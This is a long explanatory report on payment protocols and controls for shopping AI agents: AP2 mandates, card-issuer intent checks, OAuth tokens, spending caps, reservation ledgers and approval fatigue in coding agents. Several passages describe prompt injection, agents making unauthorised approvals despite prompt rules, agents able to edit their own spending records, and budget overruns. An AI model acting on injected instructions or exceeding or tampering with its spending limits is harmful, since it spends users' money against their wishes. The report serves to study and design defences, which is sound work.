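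Turning a request into a limit that a program can check usually changes the request a little. The family wanted a hotel near the beach, which a program can enforce as a walk of at most ten minutes. Under that limit, a hotel beside a motorway eight minutes from the beach passes, and a lovely one twelve minutes away fails.

Some of the easy rows are also harder to check than they look. The airline sees the fare and the hotel sees the room rate, but neither can tell whether the total exceeds $5,000. A computer can compare a cancellation deadline with the family's limit, but if the hotel describes its refund policy only in prose, a person or, quite possibly, another AI model has to interpret it.

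### How AP2 works

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Articles from that time describe intent, cart and payment mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two types of mandate in the current version, 0.2. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers the money.

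Either type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, while a closed one approves a particular basket at a particular price.

AP2 relies on digital signatures, which are codes computed from a record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the record since.

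When the user is present, a purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate for that basket.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app, shows both drafts to the user. If the user approves, typically with a fingerprint or face scan, it signs them with the user's key.
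4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and releases a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with its own basket and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts.

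The trusted surface must run on ordinary, predictable code, without a language model. AP2's designers treat the agent as a possible attacker because they assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text placed in material an agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions.

If the user wants the agent to buy in their absence, the user signs beforehand. The agent first restates its understanding of the request, and the user then signs open mandates that contain the conditions and the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. One of AP2's examples is buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. When the agent finds a match, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the user's open ones. The merchant and the credential provider must also check that the purchase meets the user's conditions.

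AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent from retrying a purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed, so that it doesn't buy the shoes twice.

A merchant can confirm that it is on the user's list, that the items are acceptable and that nobody has changed the basket. The credential provider and card network can confirm the amount, the payee, the card and the payment date. The payment mandate identifies the basket only by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, so a bank with no other information can see that the money is going to an airline but not which flight it pays for. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the shopping side of these purchases, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate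 as protecting funds.

AP2 lets a user sign with a credential from an outside issuer, but it also lets the agent's provider hold the key and sign on the user's behalf after collecting consent. In the second arrangement, the merchant relies on the provider's word that the user saw the mandate and agreed to it.

### Fitting the trip into AP2

Version 0.2 defines two kinds of condition for open checkout mandates and eight for open payment mandates. These can easily express the family's list of merchants and a price cap. AP2's documentation defines the maximum in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example, so a developer who misreads the units could set a limit wrong by a factor of 100.

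The family cannot directly limit the travel dates in AP2, because its only date condition controls when the payment happens. Flights for the wrong weekend would pass if the agent paid on time. The family could avoid this by listing the product codes of acceptable flights, since a flight on another weekend would have a different code. But somebody would have to find those flights before the family signed the mandate, which is much of the work they wanted to delegate. If the mandate names only the airline, the airline can accept an order for any flight it sells.

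Another awkward case in AP2's documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. No standard condition expresses "close to the main stage", and the seats may not have product codes until the sale opens.

The specification also has no standard condition for comparing a merchant's refund terms with what the user wanted. The merchant can still sign its returns policy along with the price, since a sample checkout in the documentation includes "30-day returns".

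AP2 ties each open payment mandate to one open checkout mandate, which an agent cannot split across several checkouts. A family booking flights from an airline and a room from a hotel would therefore seem to need two separate caps within its $5,000 total, say $3,000 and $2,000, before knowing either price. If the flights cost $2,400, the agent could not put the spare $600 towards a better hotel without a new approval. Buying both from one travel site in a single checkout would avoid this.

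The family can still add its own conditions. AP2 lets anyone define a new condition by giving it a name, a format and a method for testing it. A merchant must treat any condition it does not recognise as failed, and can then send the purchase back for the user to approve in person. A "refundable only" condition would therefore protect the family even at an airline that did not recognise it. But that airline would also send back refundable tickets, so the family would have to approve every booking there.

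### Other ways to record a request

OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in autumn 2025, soon after AP2, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. It takes a narrower approach than AP2. In OpenAI's first published version of the protocol's Delegated Payment Spec, the payment details come with a maximum amount, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. Those limits suit a buyer who has just confirmed a basket, but they don't describe what the buyer wanted. The family's preferences would therefore stay in its conversation with the agent, where neither the airline nor the bank could check them.

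American Express gives more of the checking to the card issuer. Its *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions with Amex Agentic Commerce Experiences* (2026) describes storing a customer's request as a structured contract that covers what the agent may buy, where, for how much, and when it needs further approval. The approval field corresponds to the "questions" row in the family's mandate, for which AP2 has no standard condition.

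The company built on this in October 2026 with its Intent Intelligence Framework. *Achats par IA* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, explains the steps. The agent's software sends the customer's instructions and limits to American Express, and the customer confirms their identity and approves what the agent has recorded. American Express then creates an ID for the request and a token containing its main limits. The agent exchanges this token for the payment credential it uses at checkout.

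Hannah Bozian, a vice-president at American Express, gave the example of a customer who asks for white Nike trainers in size 42. If the agent tries to buy Adidas shoes, American Express can block the payment. A bank that saw only AP2's payment mandate could not do this, because the mandate does not include the brand.

To block the Adidas shoes, American Express has to know what is in the basket. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* listed the specification for sharing basket details as under development in April 2026. VentureBeat's *Inside AMEX's agentic commerce stack* reports that the company did not disclose how it compares a basket with the original request. Comparing brands and sizes is simple enough, but deciding whether shoes meet a request for comfortable trainers would presumably need a model's judgement. Outsiders cannot tell how good that judgement is.

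The company's terms suggest that it recognizes this difficulty. It plans to protect customers from some charges caused by agent error, but may refuse a claim if the request was subjective, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. The family could probably show that an agent had booked the wrong dates, but would have a much harder time showing that a hotel was not relaxing.

Mastercard's scheme, Verifiable Intent, is closely related to AP2. Fourez (2026) announced it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a joint project with Google that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant in a single record. The scheme has three layers, according to the Legal Context Protocol's site. The bank signs a credential that connects a person to a card and lasts about a year. The user signs the limits, which last about 15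 minutes if the user is present and between 24 hours and 30 days if not. An agent acting alone then signs a record of what it did.

Mastercard's limits can cover whole categories of merchant, so a family could allow hotels in general without naming each one. But the family would need to sign again every month to keep an agent watching fares from January to April. The specification is still a draft, version 0.1, according to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*.

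EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is working on a common way for merchants, banks and networks to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Until the industry agrees on one, how much of the family's mandate anyone checks may depend on which card the family uses.

### What a signature proves

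If every signature on the family's booking is valid, the signatures show that the family, or a provider vouching for it, approved these exact limits, that the agent's key was used to approve this basket, and that the merchant offered it on these terms. The airline cannot raise the fare afterwards and claim the family agreed, and the family cannot easily deny having set the $5,000 limit. This evidence is useful in a dispute, although it does not determine who should bear the loss.

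Wagman points out that the signatures do not show whether the agent interpreted the family's preferences correctly, acted in the family's interest or was free of outside incentives. An agent might choose the hotel 40 minutes from the beach because it misread a map, or because its provider earns a commission there. If the mandate covers only the price and the city, the signed records look the same in both cases.

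A signed mandate can still record a misunderstanding, because the agent drafts it and AP2's specification leaves open how the agent works out what the user wants. AP2's documentation is therefore too optimistic in presenting signed proof of intent as directly addressing the risk that an agent misinterprets a request. Suppose the family asks for the second weekend in July, but the agent writes down Friday 16 July instead of the 9th and a parent signs without noticing. Every later check will then confirm the wrong weekend, and the signed mandate will be evidence against the family in any dispute.

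Elsewhere, the documentation makes the better claim that the conditions limit the worst outcome even when the agent chooses badly. Signed limits protect against departures from the mandate, but the user has to catch mistakes in the mandate itself on the approval screen.

### How much to specify

A tighter mandate would have caught all three of the family's problems, but only if someone had anticipated them. Booking the wrong weekend is easy to foresee, but far fewer people would think to write a rule against an airline's agent removing checked bags from the offer during a negotiation.

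Too many conditions can also leave the agent with nothing to buy. If a resort has 200 hotels and each condition independently rules out half of them, six conditions leave 200 × (1/2)⁶, or about three hotels. Ten leave 0.2 on average, so the agent will usually find nothing. Real conditions overlap, since hotels near the beach also tend to have sea views, but the number of options still falls quickly.

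A rough calculation can help decide whether a condition is worth adding. Let p be the chance that it prevents a bad purchase and L the loss it would prevent. Let q be the chance that it blocks or delays a good purchase, B the benefit lost when that happens, and w the value of the time spent writing the condition and answering any question it causes. The condition is worth adding if

p × L > q × B + w.

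The rule about asking before nonrefundable purchases is worth having for expensive flights but not for a pack of nappies, assuming the family will spot any mistake when the agent asks. If the flights cost $2,000 and the agent has a 2% chance of booking useless ones, the rule saves $40 on average. If waiting for an answer loses a good fare one time in ten, at a cost of $100, and the family's time is worth $2, the rule costs $12 on average. For a $30 pack of nappies with the same 2% error rate, the rule would save 60 cents on average but use $2 of the family's time.

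These numbers are invented, and the formula covers only conditions the family has thought of. The agent could ask about bags, cancellation and distance from the beach before it drafts the mandate. A provider that has handled thousands of trips should know what people forget, so relying on its questions seems more promising than expecting each family to write a good contract. But the provider then influences what goes into the mandate, and if it earns commissions from distant hotels, it has a reason not to ask about the beach.

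Broad instructions require less foresight. "Ask before accepting any change to what is included" would cover the missing bags even though it doesn't mention them. But the agent has to notice the change and recognise that the instruction applies. The airline and the bank cannot easily check whether it should have asked, so the family is again relying on the agent's judgement.

A detailed mandate is more worth writing for repeat purchases because it covers many orders, and it can also be simpler. According to Begeek, American Express expects agents to reorder products such as toilet paper and kitchen roll with few limits beyond price and pack size. A holiday is expensive, and the family may never repeat it. A sensible compromise would be to fix the budget, dates and bags, require the agent to ask before booking anything nonrefundable, and have it propose two or three hotels for the family to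 choose from.

### What merchants learn from a mandate

Each detail added to a mandate might also be something the family doesn't want a merchant to read. An airline that sees "up to $3,000 for flights, and we would accept a stop to save $300" knows roughly how far it can raise the fare. A request for a ground-floor room may reveal that someone has trouble with stairs.

AP2 reduces this exposure by keeping the price cap in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. The merchant receives the checkout mandate instead. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a merchant that processes its own payments could see the cap.

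Within each mandate, AP2 uses selective disclosure. The signed record contains hashes in place of the private details, and the agent reveals only the details that a particular merchant needs. The merchant recomputes the hash of a revealed detail to confirm that it belongs to the signed record. Each hash includes random data, so the merchant cannot uncover the hidden details by hashing likely guesses. If the family allows two airlines, each sees its own name and a hash in place of the other's. An airline could still count the hashes to learn how many rivals it has, so the trusted surface may add decoy hashes. Mastercard's scheme also uses selective disclosure.

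However, a merchant can only check the conditions it can see. Wagman wants merchants, payment companies and anyone who later settles a dispute to be able to verify the relevant limits, while as much as possible of what else the user told the agent stays hidden. This is feasible for a limit like "one checked bag each", which reveals very little. It is much harder for priorities, because the trade-offs a family would accept are the information most useful to an airline's agent in a negotiation.

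One way around this is to let the card issuer do the checking. Under the American Express framework described in *AMEX, Marqeta, Visa, PayPal Among Giants Announcing Fintech Products And Partnerships* (Zerucha, 2026), the issuer receives the customer's approved intent before the agent completes the transaction. The airline may learn less, but the issuer learns what the family is looking for, perhaps including trips the family never books.

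The family could also tell its priorities only to the agent, which hides them from merchants but means that nobody else can check whether the agent followed them. For the hotel, the family could put the ten-minute limit in the mandate, since this reveals little to a hotel, but it would do better to tell only the agent how much it would pay for a shorter walk.

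## Issuing credentials and enforcing spending limits

Even with a signed mandate, the family's agent needs a credential to pay with. Whoever issues it should ask how much the agent could spend with it if the agent ignored all the family's instructions.

### Why limits belong outside the model

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) recommends having an agent buy through a booking service that stores the card and enforces the spending limit itself. The easiest way to limit an agent is to paste card details into the conversation and add "spend no more than $200", but the paper gives a similar arrangement as an example of what to avoid, because it relies on the model behaving predictably and on nobody tricking it.

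A capable model will usually follow a spending limit written in its prompt, but if it misreads the limit or follows somebody else's instructions, the card will still work for a $5,000 purchase. A limit in the wallet or payment system applies regardless of what the model does. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) reports tests on browser agents in which a rule in the prompt failed to stop 7 of 10 unauthorised approvals, while a check by the service that received the requests stopped all 70.

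A spending limit kept outside the model works only if the agent can't change it. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs trials had unlocked computers, so they could have edited a file that recorded their own spending. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, requires the limits, running totals and signing keys to sit in a separate process that the agent can't alter. That process reads the payment itself and ignores the agent's description of it, because an agent could otherwise request approval for $40 to a grocer and submit $400 to someone else. Wang accepts that the limits offer no protection if the agent can call the signing software directly.

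*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the payments company ChainIT, proposes a similar limit. The model may compare invoices and propose payments, but it never gets unrestricted access to the bank credentials.

### Choosing a credential

Many firms give the agent an existing credential. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. Any website or log that captures a shared card or password gets the full card number or access to the whole account. The owner can't restrict the credential to one job, since the bank applies the same credit limit to the agent as to its owner. Revoking the agent's access means cancelling the card, which also stops any subscriptions charged to it, or changing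 the password, which locks out everyone else who uses it. The records won't distinguish the agent's purchases from the owner's.

OAuth lets a user give an app access to an account, such as an online calendar, without sharing the password. The user logs in to the calendar service itself and agrees to a list of permissions, called scopes. The service then gives the app an access token, a string of characters that the app sends with each request. The user can later withdraw that token without changing the password or affecting other apps' access.

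A scope is hard to use as a spending limit because it normally names a kind of action without the details. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of transferring $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user whether the agent may make transfers, but if the user agrees, the token also permits a transfer of $5,000 to someone else. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the authorisation include the payee and amount. Sharma and colleagues object that the user must then approve every payment separately, and that some amounts aren't known in advance, such as a quarter of whatever is in another account. Another extension, described in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), ties a token to one service, so a token for the airline won't work at the bank.

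Most OAuth tokens work for anybody who holds them. One remedy is a vault that keeps the token and gives the agent only a reference to it. The agent asks the vault to make each request, so a thief who copies the agent's memory gets nothing usable. The owner can revoke the agent's access by cancelling the reference. The vault doesn't protect against somebody who can give the agent instructions, since the agent can use the reference on that person's behalf.

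Withdrawing a token works only if the service checks for withdrawals. Blackburn and colleagues point out that a valid signature and an expiry date don't show that a token is still in force. A service that checks nothing else may keep accepting a token for hours or weeks after the user has withdrawn it.

A payment token applies the same idea to a card. When a merchant submits one, the card network looks up the real number, checks the request against the token's restrictions and passes it to the issuing bank, which makes its usual checks. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that each of Visa's tokens for ChatGPT is tied to a particular agent. A token hides the card number, as in ChatGPT Wallet, and if it is limited to a single shop, a thief has little use for it elsewhere. The owner can cancel the token without replacing the card. But the network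 can't enforce limits on anything the payment message leaves out, such as the size of a pair of shoes.

Card tokens suit purchases of ordinary size, but each payment needs its own authorisation. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) consider this too cumbersome for an agent that makes many tiny payments. Xu (2026) suggests in *The Agent Economy* that an agent might pay $0.001 for one answer from another company's model. A minimum card fee of $0.30 would be 300 times that price.

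Programmable blockchain wallets can handle such payments more cheaply. The wallet is a small program, and the computers that run the blockchain execute its rules. With a session key, a temporary signing key for the agent, a payment works like this:

1. The owner puts money in the wallet and registers the session key, with its limits and an expiry time.
2. The agent uses the key to sign each payment request.
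3. The wallet's code checks the signature, the payee, the amount and the running total, then pays or refuses.

The owner can restrict such a key narrowly, for example to $20 a day, to one supplier, until midnight. It stops working when it expires, or sooner if the owner removes it from the wallet. An older and cruder method, the token allowance, lets a named address take up to a fixed amount. (A "token" here is a unit of cryptocurrency, not a credential.) Allowances are easy to forget. In Wang's protocol, freezing an agent stops it from signing anything new but leaves existing allowances in place until the owner cancels them separately.

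Most public blockchains don't show the names of wallet owners, but anyone can read the addresses, amounts and times of payments. A supplier that knows one of a firm's addresses can therefore look up what the firm pays the supplier's competitors. Wang's protocol uses a new address for every transaction, but the addresses become linked once the owner moves leftover money from them into one place.

### When an old permission outlives the instruction

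Suppose the family connects its agent to a travel site on 1 March and approves a token that can search, book and cancel. On 22 March a parent writes, "Just compare prices today. Don't book anything." The agent misreads the message, or loses track of it after visiting forty web pages, and books a flight. The travel site never received the parent's message. It checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and includes permission to book, and since all three are true, it accepts the booking.

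A shorter expiry time would help with forgotten permissions, but even a token issued that morning would have allowed the booking. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes using software to derive a certificate from the user's current request. The certificate can narrow the agent's existing permissions but never widen them. For "just compare prices", it would allow searching and remove the booking tool from the agent's list. If the software misread the message, it might block a booking the family wanted or leave booking switched on, but it couldn't give the agent permissions beyond those in the original token.

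Sharma and colleagues go further and replace the standing permission with one that ends when the task is finished. In their system, PAuth, each service involved receives the user's task and independently works out which request to expect. If the task is to pay Citi a quarter of the Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a payment to Citi equal to the balance divided by four. Citi signs its statement of the balance so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but refuses one of $101, or one of $100 to anyone else.

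PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous, that the user has read it carefully before submitting it, and that a language model at each service can translate it correctly. A task like "Book us somewhere relaxing" would be too ambiguous. Services also learn more than they do under OAuth. For example, Chase could work out the Citi balance by multiplying the payment by four.

### How a merchant learns whose agent is calling

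If an agent logs in with its user's password, the merchant can identify only the user. Token exchange, another OAuth extension, lets the merchant identify both. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the login service, which issues a new token that names the user in one field and the agent in another. South and colleagues propose a fuller arrangement with three linked tokens: one that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and a delegation token that sets out what the agent may do for that user.

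*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the standard behind many "sign in with Google" buttons, includes a sample token for an email assistant. It contains:

- an identifier for the user
- the agent's model, version and provider
- the purpose of the delegation
- the agent's permissions, which are to read and draft emails and view the calendar
- an identifier for the conversation

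The sample expires after 24 hours. A shopping agent's token would list permission to buy things instead.

A merchant can check who signed such a token and when it expires, but not what the agent is about to do with it. Otsuka and colleagues argue that every current method has this limitation, because it authenticates the certificate or the running program, and the same agent can still exceed its instructions a moment later.

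Identification gets much harder when agents hire other agents. Suppose the family's travel agent passes the hotel search to a specialist, which uses a third agent to pay. Each step should narrow the authority, so that $5,000 for a holiday becomes $2,000 for a hotel and then $1,850 for one named hotel. The hotel would need to verify the whole chain back to the family. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for this in April 2026. Services also lack a common vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one company's token permits "travel purchases" and the next permits "lodging and extras", a computer can't reliably tell whether the second is narrower.

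"Know Your Agent" checks are meant to verify agents much as banks verify new customers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says they should establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority at the moment of the transaction. Several companies already sell parts of this. Vouched verifies agents, Skyfire links agents' identities to a directory of services and to payments, and HUMAN Security helps websites tell authorised agents from malicious bots. Otsuka and colleagues report that such products use incompatible credential formats, so an agent may have to prove its identity again at each shop. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats reliability as a separate claim from identity that needs its own evidence. This seems right, because every agent that lost money in the Andon Labs trials could have passed an identity check.

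All this identification reduces users' privacy. A shop that receives the same user identifier on every visit can build a history of that person's purchases, and two shops that receive it can combine their histories. An agent might visit fifty shops before buying from one, so it could give the identifier to far more shops than its owner would. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) applies selective disclosure to identity, so that a user could prove they are over 18, or have passed a bank's identity check, without revealing the underlying personal details.

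*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an arrangement in China that divides the information between institutions. The Ministry of Public Security's identity service checks each person once, and a different body links each new agent's key to the identifier that person received, so users don't repeat the identity check for every agent. The paper concedes that checking people only once gives weaker protection against those who lend their identity to someone else's agents.

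Xu would drop the human sponsor. He proposes that agents create their own identities, hold their own wallets and build reputations that serve as collateral, because people could never supervise millions of them individually. The scale problem is real, but his proposal seems to offer little protection to anyone owed a refund. By Xu's own account, anyone can create a new identity by generating a pair of keys, and an agent with a new identity has no reputation to lose. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues more persuasively that a person or institution should remain the legal principal, and that designers should aim to increase the number of actions people can safely delegate.

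### What each control blocks

Blackburn and colleagues illustrate their protocol with an invented company, Acme Corp. Jane, its finance director, can approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. She authorizes a purchasing agent to spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month, only with approved cloud-computing vendors. The agent cannot pass this authority on. The table adds a time window and a minimum balance, two of the eight checks in Wang's protocol. The figures for these two checks are invented, as are all the blocked tasks.

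| Control | Setting | A legitimate task it blocks or delays |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | $5,000 | Buying a $5,400 annual plan to replace bills of $500 a month |
| Cap per period | $25,000 a month | Paying an ordinary invoice that arrives after three expensive weeks |
| Approved payees | Listed cloud vendors | Renting servers elsewhere while the usual vendor is down |
| Time window | Weekdays, 9 to 5 | Buying extra capacity when the website is busy on a Saturday night |
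| No passing on of authority | Applies to all payments | Letting a specialist agent find and buy the cheapest storage |
| Approval threshold | Any new payee or larger sum | Taking a discount that expires while Jane is on a flight |
| Minimum balance | $10,000 stays in the account | Paying a bill today out of money that tomorrow's receipts will replace |

A cap per payment achieves little without a cap per period, since an agent can split a large purchase or repeat a small one. Even with both, Acme's agent could spend its entire monthly allowance in five payments within a few minutes. A time window can concentrate the risk. Wang warns that someone who controls an agent could queue payments for the moment the window opens and use up the day's budget within seconds.

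How a limit defines its period also affects how much an agent can spend in a short time. Wang's daily and weekly limits are rolling and cover the last 24 hours and seven days, but the monthly limit follows the calendar. If a calendar-month cap of $25,000 were the only limit, an agent could spend $25,000 on 31 January and another $25,000 on 1 February.

Narrower caps can reduce the number of legitimate tasks that a limit blocks. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system that caps what each employee spends on AI models. An employee who uses up the budget for an expensive family of models can still use others. A cap that a manager adds halfway through the month counts what the employee has already spent. A household could similarly cap holiday spending separately, so that an expensive holiday doesn't block the next order of nappies.

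Several permissions can also combine to allow more spending than the owner intended. In Wang's protocol, a payment goes ahead if it satisfies any one of the agent's policies, so a $50 limit for one shop has no effect if an older policy allows $500 anywhere. Wang also keeps separate totals for each currency, so an agent with a $100 limit in each of two dollar-backed cryptocurrencies can spend $200.

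A ban on passing spending authority to other agents is simple to enforce, but it rules out useful specialists. The alternative is to divide the budget. In *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for AI agents, an agent that hands work to another must give it part of its own allowance, so the two can't both spend the same money. If a travel agent with $5,000 gives a hotel agent $2,000, it keeps $3,000. Because of a small coding error, an early version accepted negative amounts, which would have let an agent raise its own limit. Handing over minus $2,000 would have left the travel agent with $7,000. The developers fixed this in the next release.

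Approval thresholds let people make an exception without loosening the standing limits. When Acme's agent wants to pay $50,000 to a new vendor, it prepares the payment, and Jane and a second approver sign a hash of the exact details. If anyone then changes the vendor's bank account, the hash no longer matches and the approvals become invalid. The $5,000 limit still applies to the agent's next payment. This process doesn't ensure that approvers read the details carefully before signing.

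A payment can satisfy all of these controls and still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 limit does not mean an agent told to pay $100 may pay $499. Acme's agent could overpay an approved vendor by $1,000 every week without breaking a rule, so someone still has to compare each payment with the invoice.

### Two payments against one budget

Per-period caps have a weakness that appears only when payments arrive close together. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, Acme's agent has $5,000 left of its monthly $25,000 when two proposals for $4,000 each arrive at the same moment. The remaining budget covers either one but not both.

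Suppose the system checks each payment separately and updates the total after paying:

1. The check on payment A finds $5,000 remaining and passes it.
2. Before the system has recorded A, the check on payment B also finds $5,000 remaining and passes it.
3. Both payments go out. The agent has spent $8,000, and the monthly total is $28,000.

Each check was correct for the balance it read. The error occurs because several requests can read the same balance before any of them changes it. It grows with the number of requests, so ten such payments arriving together could spend $40,000.

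A reservation ledger closes the gap by checking and setting aside the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Let C be the cap, S the amount already spent and R the amount reserved for payments in progress. The ledger accepts a new payment of amount a only if

S + R + a ≤ C,

and immediately adds a to R. For payment A, $20,000 + $0 + $4,000 is $24,000, which is under the cap, so R becomes $4,000. For payment B, $20,000 + $4,000 + $4,000 is $28,000, so the ledger refuses it. When A settles, its $4,000 moves from R to S. If A definitely fails, the $4,000 becomes available again.

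*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice, though with the bills agents run up by using AI models, not with purchases. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from public reports about 21 software projects. He searched specifically for overruns, so the collection can't show how common they are. He also ran an experiment in which several agents drew on one budget at once. They overspent in all 30 runs with careless accounting, but in none with any of three disciplined methods. One of these methods was an ordinary counter with a lock, which makes requests wait their turn, so a firm doesn't need a blockchain or a new protocol to enforce a shared budget.

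Reservations tie up money. An agent often can't know in advance what using a model will cost, and Khan's default method reserved four to six times the cost of the work. At five times the cost, a $2,000 budget would support only $400 of work at a time. More precise estimates brought the reservation close to the true cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each request. Most purchases have a known price, so the excess reserved should be much smaller, although taxi fares, hotel extras and overseas delivery charges would still need some margin.

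Lost messages are harder to handle. If the connection fails just after the agent submits a payment, the system can't tell whether the payment went through. Releasing the reservation could allow overspending, and sending the payment again could pay the vendor twice. Blackburn and colleagues would have the system check the payment's status with the payment network before trying again. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, charges the full reserved amount to the budget when it has no better measurement. This protects the budget, but if the payment never went through, it can leave too little to pay a legitimate bill.

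The ledger also approves payments in the order they arrive. If payment A was for spare storage and payment B kept the company's website running, the ledger kept spending within the budget but refused the more important payment. Somebody needs to see the refusal and be able to override it.

A ledger can enforce a limit only on the payments that pass through it. A bank's hold on a card works similarly, by reducing what the cardholder can spend elsewhere. But if the family gives its agent cards from two banks, neither bank sees the other's holds. To enforce a combined limit, the family needs one wallet or service that handles every payment.

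### What has been deployed and tested

OAuth is widely used on the web, and agents now make real purchases with card tokens. But ChatGPT Wallet asks the user to approve each purchase, so its launch provides little evidence about agents that spend up to a standing limit without asking each time. Visa's scheme with OpenAI is meant to allow such limits, but it had no launch date when the companies announced it. The Next Web found a warning on Visa's product page that the final version might lack some of the features described.

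Token allowances and programmable wallets also work on public blockchains today, but much of the agent-specific work that Zhang and colleagues survey consists of research designs and early systems. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses in production a full set of standards for identifying software. This is good evidence that a firm can identify its own agents, but it doesn't show that an unfamiliar store could identify a family's shopping agent.

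In laboratory tests by Sharma and colleagues, PAuth made no mistakes on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 altered or unauthorised requests. By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with wrongly blocking up to 3% of legitimate tasks and missing up to about 0.5% of bad requests, provided that future cases resemble the test, which attackers would try to prevent. Adoption is the larger obstacle, because every bank and shop involved would have to run a model that interprets customers' tasks.

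Wang has built working software for AESP and written 208 tests to check that the code does what Wang intended. The claims about its usefulness are still hypotheses: that the policy checks will stop at least 90% of unauthorised transactions, hold up at most 5% of legitimate ones, and add less than a fifth of a second to a typical payment. Even if the first is correct, up to one in ten unauthorised payments could get through. *Provable Authority* offers less evidence. It works through the Acme example but reports no measurements, and its authors are executives of the company that would sell the system.

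Chains of agents that buy things across several companies are the least ready for use. Until merchants can verify these chains, a firm can let specialist agents search and negotiate but make all payments through a single wallet with its own caps and reservation ledger. Purchases are somewhat slower because each one has to go through that wallet, but the specialist agents don't need credentials that can spend money.

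## Choosing who approves each action

Acme's purchasing agent can't pay more than $5,000 at once, but it could still pay $900 for servers nobody needs. A principal has three ways to control payments within the limits. Under per-action approval, a person allows or refuses each action before it runs. Under automated review, a separate model allows the action, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Under a standing rule, the principal decides in advance to allow a kind of action, such as any purchase from a new shop, forbid it or require the agent to ask first.

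Most of the evidence on these methods comes from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Approving a command differs from approving a payment, but in both cases a person who wants to get on with other things is shown a short description and a button.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

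People who approve almost every request may still be reviewing them carefully. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would also approve 97. Better evidence about attention comes from Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command. This comparison is also imperfect, because a programmer may reject a plan just to ask for changes.

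Some programmers also admit to being careless when approving requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

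Others avoid the prompts altogether. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting any command run without approval. Another 43% had let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which gives it nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A provider that asks for approval too often can therefore end up with less control than one that asks occasionally. A shopper tired of approving nappy purchases might similarly paste a card number into the conversation to avoid the prompts.

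### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested people's attention in the study it published in August. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding task in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were part of an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

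The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

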